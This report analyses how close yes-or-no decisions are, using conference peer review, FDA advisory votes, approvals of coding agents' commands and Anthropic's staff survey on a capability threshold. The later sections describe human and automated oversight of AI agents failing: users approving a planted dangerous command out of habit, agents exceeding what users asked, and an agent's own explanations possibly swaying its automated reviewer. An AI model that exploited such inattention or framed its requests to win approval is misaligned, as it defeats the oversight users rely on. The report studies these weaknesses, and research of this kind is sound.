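In 2014, the organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two committees that worked separately. The 2021 organisers repeated this with about five times as many papers. The reviewers did not know which papers had a duplicate, and in 2021 neither did the area chairs. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reanalysed the 2014 experiment, which they had run themselves. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported the 2021 results.

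| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The chance figures are for committees that accept about the same share of papers but pick them at random. The real committees did better than chance, but other reviewers would still have rejected about half of the papers they accepted.

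The 2014 estimate is imprecise because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a second committee would agree with between 38% and a little over 60% of the first committee's acceptances. The larger experiment gave almost the same result, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

The 2021 figures also have some flaws. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and the organisers counted these as agreements to reject. Without them, the rate of disagreement rises to 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that had given higher scores, and for 50 papers they replied only to that committee, so the two committees did not always have the same material.

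### Why a low acceptance rate hides disagreement

A disagreement rate of 23% means that the committees agreed about 77% of papers, which sounds fairly reassuring. Most of that agreement was about rejections. Suppose each committee accepts a share a of the papers, and the other committee rejects a share r of those. Then

rate of disagreement = 2 × a × r.

The formula has a factor of 2 because each committee accepts some papers that the other rejects. For 2021, the rate of disagreement is 2 × 0.227 × 0.506 = 0.23. If the acceptance rate a is small, the rate of disagreement must be small too, even if the committees accept almost entirely different papers.

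Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened with stricter or looser standards. Area chairs had marked some accepted papers that could be "bumped down" and some rejected papers that could be "bumped up". The committees had also selected a few papers for talks or special mention.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | By chance | Acceptances the other committee would reject |
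|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 89% |
| All but the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 51% |
| Actual decisions plus the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 43% |

(The paper gives 5.8% for the disagreement in the top row, but its own counts give 48 of 882, or 5.4%.)

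Under the strictest standard, the committees would have agreed about nearly 95% of papers, but one would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. Selecting papers for a talk also involves judging their broad appeal, so it may be a noisier task than deciding which papers are good enough.

The same thing happens when the rare answer is a warning. Reviewers could flag a paper for an ethics review, and one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers while the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The two sets gave the same answer for about 96% of the papers, yet when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too. An organisation that measures how consistently its overseers block dangerous proposals could likewise overstate their consistency if it reports only their overall agreement.

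### From disagreement to close cases

Let p be the chance that a randomly assembled committee would accept a particular paper. Two committees then disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% if p is 0.5, 18% if p is 0.9 and 2% if p is 0.99. The overall disagreement rate averages this probability over all papers, so it mostly reflects those near the cutoff. Because the rate measures closeness relative to noise, a high rate can come from narrow margins, noisy committees or both.

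We can use the normal model to estimate how many papers were close. Suppose each committee's leaning is the sum of a part that all committees would share and a random part that differs between committees. To produce the 2021 results, the leanings of two committees must have a correlation of about 0.56. The final average scores had a correlation of 0.59, so the model seems reasonable. It implies the following distribution:

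| Chance of acceptance by a random committee | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | 66% |
| 25% to 75% | 29% |
| Above 75% | 5% |

Fewer than 2% of papers would have had more than a 90% chance. Many papers were safe rejections, but hardly any were safe acceptances.

A cruder model fits just as well. Suppose 45% of the papers had a 50% chance of acceptance by each committee and the rest had no chance. We would then expect both committees to accept 100 papers, only one to accept 201 and neither to accept 581, compared with the actual 99, 203 and 580. With only two verdicts per paper, we cannot tell which model is closer to the truth.

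In both models, if a favourable description of the same research raised every committee's leaning by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, the acceptance rate would rise by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 35 of the 882 papers.

The experiments did not test whether the way a paper is described can change its verdict. Both committees read the same paper, including the same title and account of its results. If an author's wording made a weak result look impressive to both committees, both would accept the paper, which would count as agreement. The rate of disagreement is therefore a rough guide to how many verdicts a framing shift could reverse, but not to how many were reversed that way.

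Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Among the papers accepted in 2014, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations over the next seven years. Among the rejected papers they could trace, they found a weak correlation of 0.22. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

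### Disagreement between committees that were each sure

After the 2021 conference, the organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written about disputed papers, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the respondents described the paper as "borderline" and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

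The borderline papers are consistent with small random differences pushing committees to either side of the cutoff. In some other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. These cases were not close in the usual sense, because the committees disagreed as a result of knowing different things. A better search for errors would have helped more than a better way of weighing the evidence.

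For 24 papers, every member of one committee favoured acceptance and every member of the other favoured rejection. A unanimous committee is therefore weaker evidence of a wide margin than it appears. Reviewers discuss papers before the decision, and a persuasive member can change the others' minds.

The 2014 scores also suggest that reviewers on the same committee influence one another. Cortes and Lawrence separated each score into the paper's general quality, the reviewer's overall generosity and the reviewer's opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, half of the remaining variance came from individual opinion, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers. If opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers per committee would cancel much of this variation and raise the correlation between committees to about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55.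 Discussion may explain the gap by drawing reviewers toward their own committee's view, which the model then counts as part of the paper's quality.

### Votes on new drugs

At an FDA advisory committee meeting, the company seeking approval and the agency's own staff both give presentations. The committee's members discuss the evidence and then vote on questions the agency has written. Their votes are only advice, and the FDA tends to request them for its more difficult decisions.

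Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on approval of a new drug. The majority was in favour 149 times and against 66 times, and four votes were tied. Of the 59 votes on new uses for existing drugs, 36 were in favour, 21 were against, one was tied and one could not be classified. Where a committee voted on several questions about the same drug, the researchers counted a majority in favour on any one question as a positive vote, so these figures may slightly overstate support.

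The five ties allow a rough estimate of how many votes were very close. A tie is possible only when an even number of members vote. If half of the committees had an even number of voters, about 3.6% of those committees' votes were tied. With an odd number of voters, the closest results are a one-vote majority for yes and a one-vote majority for no. If each of these was as common as a tie was on the even-numbered committees, about 7% of the odd-numbered committees' votes had a majority of one. About 5% of all votes were then either tied or decided by one person.

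Unanimous votes were much more common. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 1,091 questions from 563 meetings about drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before August 2007 and 26% afterwards. The other 74% in the later period ranged from votes with a single dissenter to nearly even splits.

The share fell when the FDA switched its committees from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007. Until then, members announced their votes one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the sequential votes did go against the member's own assessment for this reason. Their model also compares a member's leaning with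 a cutoff, which is higher for more cautious members.

Less copying is one possible explanation for the fall in unanimity after 2007. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics after that year, and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes most of the fall to this. Members who must vote without seeing the others' votes have more reason to question their colleagues beforehand. The new voting procedure applied to every committee at once, so there is no comparison group, and other developments around 2007 may have contributed. Whether members used to copy each other or discuss fewer topics, a unanimous vote from before 2007 is weaker evidence that the case was clear than a later one.

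### How often the agency disagreed

The FDA makes its own decision after the committee votes, so how often it departs from the committee's advice is another measure of how close the verdicts are. Daval and colleagues found that by November 2022 the agency had followed 262 of 298 recommendations and departed from the other 36 (12%). *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) reports a higher departure rate of 22% for 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015.

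The two studies also differ on the direction of the departures. In the 2019 study, three quarters of them were stricter than the committee had recommended. For new drugs, Daval and colleagues found 20 approvals after a negative vote and only five refusals after a positive one. Daval and colleagues followed the drugs for longer, and approvals after a negative vote took a median of almost two years. By then the company may have produced new evidence, so many of these approvals were probably not based on the same evidence the committee had considered. New evidence could also explain why six drugs received a negative vote at one meeting and a positive one at a later meeting.

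The 2019 study found that the FDA departed from a committee's advice more often when the committee was less united. According to BioWorld, the researchers measured unity by the share of members who voted with the majority. We would expect this pattern if split votes indicate cases near the agency's own cutoff. The FDA may also find it easier to overrule a divided committee than a united one, which would produce the same pattern even if the agency had no doubts.

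### When a split committee is not undecided

A narrow vote, like an approval rate near 50%, can come from undecided members or from confident members who disagree.

Two committees of 13 might both vote 7 to 6, but a presenter has much more influence if the members are undecided than if they are firmly divided. If every member has a 50% chance of voting yes, an unfavourable framing shift of 0.2 lowers the chance of a yes majority from 50% to 28%, because a majority vote amplifies a shift that all the voters share. If seven members lean towards yes and six towards no, each by two standard deviations of the noise, the same shift lowers that chance from 87% to 79%.

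Members' explanations of their votes give some idea of which kind of committee is more common. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined 990 explanations that members of the FDA's cancer-drug committee gave between 2008 and 2022. Members mentioned difficulty deciding in only 92 of them (9.3%). One member described the decision as "51-49 in my head", and another would have preferred a scale from 1 to 10.

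This suggests that votes often split because members disagree rather than because they are all unsure. But the researchers did not compare difficulty with the closeness of the vote, so the difficult decisions could have been concentrated in the closest votes. Members also explained their votes in public afterward, when some may have preferred to sound confident. Even a confident member can give a different answer to a different question, so the 9.3% does not estimate how many votes a presenter could change.

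### One vote on Avandia and several majorities

Most FDA committee votes offer two answers. In July 2010, a committee of 33 chose from five options for rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. Some studies had suggested that it increased the risk of heart attacks. As reported in I.M. Matters' *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010), the main results were:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the drug | 12 |
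| Restrict its sale and strengthen the warnings | 10 |
| Strengthen the warnings only | 7 |
| Make no changes | 3 |

One member abstained, and nobody chose the fifth option.

Withdrawal received the most votes, but most members wanted Avandia to stay on the market. Pink Sheet (2010), a trade publication, noted that the FDA could defend withdrawing the drug because no other option had more support, or defend keeping it available because 20 of the 33 members agreed. The American Heart Association reported the vote as 20 to 12 in favour of keeping the drug. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) instead described three nearly equal groups that wanted mild, moderate and extreme action.

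The options run from no action to withdrawal, so a yes-or-no question would have placed a cutoff somewhere along that range. If members had answered in line with their actual choices, three possible questions would have produced these results:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should the FDA withdraw the drug? | 12 | 20 |
| Should the FDA either withdraw the drug or restrict its sale? | 22 | 10 |
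| Should the FDA take any action at all? | 29 | 3 |

A journalist could accurately write a headline that experts had backed Avandia, based on the first question, or that they wanted to curb it, based on the second. The difference comes entirely from where the cutoff is, since no member has to change their mind about the drug. It is larger than a framing shift would normally produce, because the seven members who wanted stronger warnings and the ten who wanted restrictions can be grouped in different ways.

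The median vote gives a more stable answer. When the 32 votes are ordered from the mildest option to the strictest, the 16th and 17th are both for restrictions. If members prefer options closer to their own choice, restrictions would beat withdrawal by 20 to 12 and stronger warnings alone by 22 to 10. The FDA also chose restrictions, limiting prescribing later in 2010.

Restrictions came second in the count, so choosing the option with the most votes would have given a different result. Which option is in the middle also depends on which options the agency lists. If the agency had left out restrictions, the ten members who wanted them would have had to choose between withdrawal and warnings, and either could have won.

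Three years later, another committee considered a new analysis of a safety trial. The Hospitalist reports that 13 members voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to leave them as they were and one to withdraw the drug. Twenty of the 26 members wanted to loosen or lift the restrictions, but 19 wanted to keep some form of restriction or withdraw the drug, because the 13 who voted to modify the restrictions count toward both majorities.

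Answers to separate questions can also seem to conflict. When a committee first considered Avandia in 2007, it voted 20 to 3 that the data suggested a higher risk of restricted blood flow to the heart in people with type 2 diabetes. According to Healio (2010), it then voted 22 to 1 that the balance of risks and benefits supported keeping the drug on the market. The votes are consistent, since a drug can have a serious risk and still be worth using. But someone who reported only one vote would give a very different impression of the committee's view.

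### What the FDA asks its advisers

The FDA has tried to limit the influence of wording. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends questions that have few qualifications, contain no double negatives, and are not leading. Members should settle what a question means before they vote and should not discuss its meaning during the vote. If the question is still unclear, the chair or the responsible official may reword it and hold another vote. A second vote can correct a misunderstanding, but it also gives whoever runs the meeting another chance to get a different answer.

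Daval and colleagues found that committees considering approval sometimes voted on whether the benefits outweighed the risks and sometimes on whether the drug should be approved. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the question was whether the FDA should delay approval until more trial results were available, so a yes was a vote against immediate approval. Committee members may find it easier to support caution when asked about a delay than when asked about a rejection, although a delay is also a different course of action.

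Greenberg and colleagues found that members had more difficulty with some types of question than with others:

| Question | Estimated share of votes described as difficult |
|---|---|
| Should the drug be approved? | 4% |
| Does the drug have a favourable balance of risks and benefits? | 9% |
| Is a randomised trial needed? | 15% |
| Should the approved use be withdrawn or maintained? | 19% |

One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval but disliked having to vote on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, so the choice between two apparently similar questions mattered to that member. But the table does not show that the wording caused the difficulty, because the FDA asked different questions about different drugs. The agency may ask about withdrawal mainly when the evidence is already mixed.

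Some officials wanted fewer votes. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, criticised yes-or-no decisions on a single question as "gladiator votes" and wanted committees to put more emphasis on discussion. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes the difficulties that followed when a committee discussed an important opioid issue without voting. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged the FDA to keep, and perhaps increase, votes on whether drugs work and whether to approve them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% of the 30 committee members surveyed gave voting the highest of five ratings for importance. Members may naturally value their own vote, but a discussion without one also leaves the agency more freedom to decide what its advisers meant.

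Daval and colleagues suggest future research on how wording affects these votes. Existing records cannot settle the question because each committee answered only one version of its question. Randomly assigning different wordings within a committee would conflict with the FDA's aim of having everyone vote on the same question, but the agency could run such a test with former members, using evidence from past meetings.

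## Approving a coding agent's commands and plans

A programmer supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and takes actions on the programmer's computer, may have to approve or reject hundreds of commands in a day. An FDA committee, by contrast, discusses one drug at length before it votes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. A permission prompt shows the proposed command, and the user allows or refuses it. The user is the overseer, and the agent is the presenter because it chooses the command and may explain it.

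A command is one step in a task the user has already assigned. If the user refuses it, the agent can often reach the same goal another way. An agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and that decision covers its approach to the whole task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting an action from rejecting an approach. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a file, a plain "no" leaves it unclear whether the agent should keep the file and carry on or rethink its approach to the whole task.

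### Approval rates for prompts and plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The figure for prompts was 93% in March, when the company published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The approval formula from the first section gives these results for a framing shift of 0.2:

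| | Current approval rate | After a favourable shift | After an unfavourable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 97% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| Plans | 61% | 68.4% | 53.2% |

A favourable description would raise the approval rate by about 1 percentage point for prompts and about 7 for plans. But it would remove more than a third of all prompt rejections, compared with about a fifth of plan rejections. If those few prompt rejections are the ones that stop harmful commands, the 1-point increase could matter a good deal.

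These calculations treat all prompts as equally far from the cutoff, which is surely wrong. An approval rate over many users and requests does not show how close any one decision was. Suppose 94% of prompts are for routine commands that everyone approves, and users are evenly torn about the other 6%. The approval rate is still 97%, but a shift of 0.2 adds only half a percentage point, all of it from the close cases. The figure for plans is just as ambiguous. Some users may reject a plan they largely like because they want one change, and others may dislike the whole approach.

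The 97% also covers only requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect less careful users, better agents or a different mix of people and commands.

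### One dangerous command

Anthropic suspected that many users were approving prompts out of habit, so it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

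Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If we read the 86.4% approval rate as a leaning, the average tester was 1.1 standard deviations above the cutoff, firmly in favour of a command that would do serious damage. It is much more likely that most testers did not take in what they were approving. To represent this, let a be the chance that the overseer reads and understands the request, and suppose that anyone who does not simply approves it. Then

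P(approve) = (1 − a) + a × Φ(x + s − c).

The framing shift s now affects only the people who read the command. If readers reject the dangerous command 99% of the time, about 14% of the testers must have read it. A favourable shift of 0.2 would lower the share who caught it by only 0.1 percentage points, because readers reject it by a wide margin and the others ignore the description. Doubling the share who read would double the number of refusals.

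So habitual approval and close choices need different remedies. Someone who approves out of habit may need fewer prompts, or software that blocks dangerous commands before they reach a person. A more balanced description won't help much if they don't read it. Someone who has read a request carefully and is still torn could benefit from a better description or a clearer rule, but fewer prompts will not settle the decision.

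The 13.6% figure calls for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support a new default, auto mode, in which a program, rather than the user, reviews commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have been faster or less careful workers from the start. The article omits how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't separate their ability to recognise danger from their general readiness to refuse.

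Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 89.6%. In the March tests, however, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said then that auto mode should not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review those changes themselves.

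### What other researchers have found

Independent studies also suggest that people review agents' work less carefully as they get used to it, though none repeated the test with a dangerous command. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, equivalent to a shift of 0.18. Most of the other reviews were not rejections, since many only commented. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

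The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality to rule this out. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. That fits growing trust in agents, whether or not that trust was justified.

Developers who review code carefully do not always review commands as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is a gap in oversight because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

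In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those asked about permission requests said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Either people overstate their care, or Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been with their own files, or both.

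Some users read a prompt and still cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Paying more attention would not have helped much in those 31 cases, because the users needed to know what the command would do. Incident reports leave out the occasions when a prompt worked, so these numbers do not measure how often prompts fail.

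### Choices that were probably close

Evidence of close choices must come from requests that people understand and disagree about. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

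One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first chose a rule (always allow, never allow or ask each time) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Most chose to be asked. The table shows how often people approved the seven extra actions when the assistant asked them.

| Action | Asked about everything | Asked after setting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
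| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Under the normal model, all the actions except the phone call shifted by about 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. Part of this shift is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the request, so they do not appear in the second column. If we include them and the actions that ran automatically, 60% of the extra actions went ahead in the second group and 40% in the first.

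The large difference between the groups suggests that many people were close to the cutoff rather than firmly divided. Both groups read the same descriptions but followed different procedures, so this was not a pure framing shift. The second group also had fewer prompts, and Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. People who had already set rules may have felt less need to refuse, but the experiment did not test this.

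Even the first group rejected 60% of the extra actions, while 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. People in the first group had only 18 decisions to make, and judging those actions was their whole task rather than an interruption to other work.

### How wording changes the answer to a permission request

Experiments on smartphone permissions come closer to isolating the effect of wording. An app must ask to use the camera or the user's location, and its developer can often add a sentence explaining why. In 2014, Tan and colleagues tested such explanations on 772 users. Berke and Johnson (2026) recount in *Approximate vs Precise* that users approved requests with a reason more often than requests without one, whatever the reason was.

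*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) varied the wording more systematically. In the study, 960 people each allowed or denied four imaginary access requests, making 3,840 decisions in all. The baseline was a vague, impersonal sentence stating that the app could not work correctly without the permission. The table converts the results into approval rates for a typical participant and into shifts on the normal model.

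| Wording | Approval | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64% | |
| Adds a promise not to collect or transfer personal data | 72% | +0.22 |
| Adds a reminder that the user can change the permission later | 69% | +0.15 |
| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | 56% | −0.21 |

If the user believes the promise, it is new information, so it is not a pure framing shift. The reminder is closer to one, since users can change the permission whether or not the app mentions it. The polite wording lowered approval, perhaps because it made the permission seem optional. If so, some participants were responding to what they took to be a fact about the app.

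These shifts are about the size of the 0.2 used for Claude Code, and they moved approval by 5 to 8 points because the baseline was not far from 50%. Giving a specific reason instead of a vague one had no significant effect on the decision, and neither did stating what the app could do with the permission instead of what it could not do without it. The last of these changes is the closest to the lives saved and lost in the disease problem.

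Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, found no effect of stated reasons. They randomly assigned 2,579 Android users to see location requests from three imaginary apps with no reason, an informative reason, an uninformative reason, or a reason that mentioned advertising. After the last request, from a ride-sharing app, only 32% could identify the reason they had seen.

Inattention could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. The wallpaper app was allowed to use location by 57% of participants, so a shift of 0.2 in everyone would have added about 8 points, which an experiment of this size would probably have detected. If only a third of participants read the reason, the increase would have been 2 or 3 points, which is easy to miss. Berke and Johnson also found no effect among the participants who had identified the reason correctly. But they checked this only for the ride-sharing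 app, which 98% of all participants allowed, so even a shift of 0.2 would have added less than 1 point.

Elbitar and colleagues, by contrast, told participants in their experiment to read each request carefully. Wording seems to matter most for people who read a request and have no strong view about it. When users approve out of habit, the presenter has less influence over the answer, but only because the users are barely deciding.

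The apps in these experiments were imaginary, so nobody had real data at stake. Unlike those apps, a coding agent can write a new explanation for each command. With this in mind, Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included that material, the reviewer performed worse on the test of agents that had exceeded their instructions, possibly because the agent's own framing influenced the decision. Without it, however, the reviewer sometimes cannot determine where the agent got a detail such as the name of a job to cancel.

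## A staff survey on whether an AI model had crossed a safety threshold

AI companies also make yes-or-no decisions about whole models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the entire job of an entry-level researcher at the company, because a yes would trigger further safety duties. Its automated tests were no longer enough to decide this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five gave answers that suggested the model could do the job. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold.

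### What Anthropic had to decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI, set several capability thresholds at the time. The survey concerned one of them, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. Anthropic was concerned that a model with this ability could speed up AI development until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer kept pace.

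A yes would have changed Anthropic's formal verdict more than its actions. Crossing the threshold required the company to meet a certain security standard, which it already applied to Opus 4.6. It also required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, and to explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. With its previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

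Several of the automated tests gave results close to a threshold:

| Test | Result for Opus 4.6 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research tasks, average score | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Forecasting error, medium version (lower is better) | 5.76 | 5.8 |
| Forecasting error, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Speeding up specialised code | 190×, or 427× with experimental software | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work |
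| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 66% | 90% |

A low score on the research tasks would have shown that the model was below the threshold for automating a researcher, but a score above 0.6 showed only that the test could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests' limits, so Anthropic concluded that they no longer provided useful evidence that the model was below the threshold.

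### From five yes answers to none

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). They were to answer yes if they thought this was more than 50% likely. In this report's terms, each employee was an overseer, their probability estimate was the leaning, 50% was the cutoff, and whoever wrote the survey was the presenter. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the final decision.

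| First answer | Employees |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted only the last five. It had some reason to question their answers, because several were hard to reconcile with what they had written elsewhere in the survey. Some thought the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some estimated that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

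Anthropic had evidence beyond the survey's main question. Employees reported that the model struggled to revise its plans and to keep track of large codebases. A separate review of its use inside the company found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" in which "the margin to the threshold is unclear", and expected near-future models to cross the threshold.

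The decision had a second cutoff, the number of yes answers that would count as crossing the threshold, and Anthropic had not set it in advance. The company broadly expected a model at the threshold to receive many yes answers, from most or all of its research areas. Five out of 16 might not have met that standard, so the verdict could well have been the same without the follow-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, asks in *Claude Opus 4.6* how many yes answers would have forced Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed, and whether it was more than one. Nobody can say, because Anthropic never specified the number.

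### What a cutoff of 50% hides

An employee who put the chance of replacement at 1% and one who put it at 49% would both have answered "unlikely". Two employees at 49% and 51% would have given opposite answers, although they nearly agreed.

The number of yes answers is therefore a poor measure of how much the group's opinion changed. The table shows three ways five yes answers could have become none while the other 11 people's opinions stayed the same.

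| Change in each of the five people's estimates | Yes answers | Fall in the average of all 16 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 5 to 0 | 0.6 points |
| 70% to 30% | 5 to 0 | 12.5 points |
| 95% to 5% | 5 to 0 | 28 points |

Estimates can also change a lot without changing any answers. If the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had all raised their estimates from 5% to 45%, the group's average would have risen by 27.5 percentage points.

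A sample of 16 is also small. Even if one in six of Anthropic's technical staff would have answered yes, 16 people chosen at random would include none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic had previously surveyed its heaviest users, but this time it deliberately included people from other parts of the company. Either choice could skew the result, because heavy users know the model best but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

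### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey as evidence in a later risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, assessed that evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, although it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

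Two of METR's criticisms concern framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL 4 is the next level of safety measures) and opened with a statement that the answers would be a main input on ruling that level out or in. The most important question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the title and opening could plausibly make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, and that the table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do.

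It also objected to the selective follow-up, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. But it classed the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues.

METR thought the answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so even if every respondent had chosen it, the risk could have been anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR also doubted that employees could estimate these probabilities well, partly because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

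One of the five employees never directly answered the threshold question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still counted the reply as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

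The survey question was about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic's report left out "modest", which also made the result look slightly stronger. Someone could consistently think that modest improvements would not be enough but larger ones would.

METR did not find evidence of misconduct. It had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on employees, though it had seen only summaries of them. It accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because METR's own tests supported this and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. If METR had had only Anthropic's original report to rely on, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

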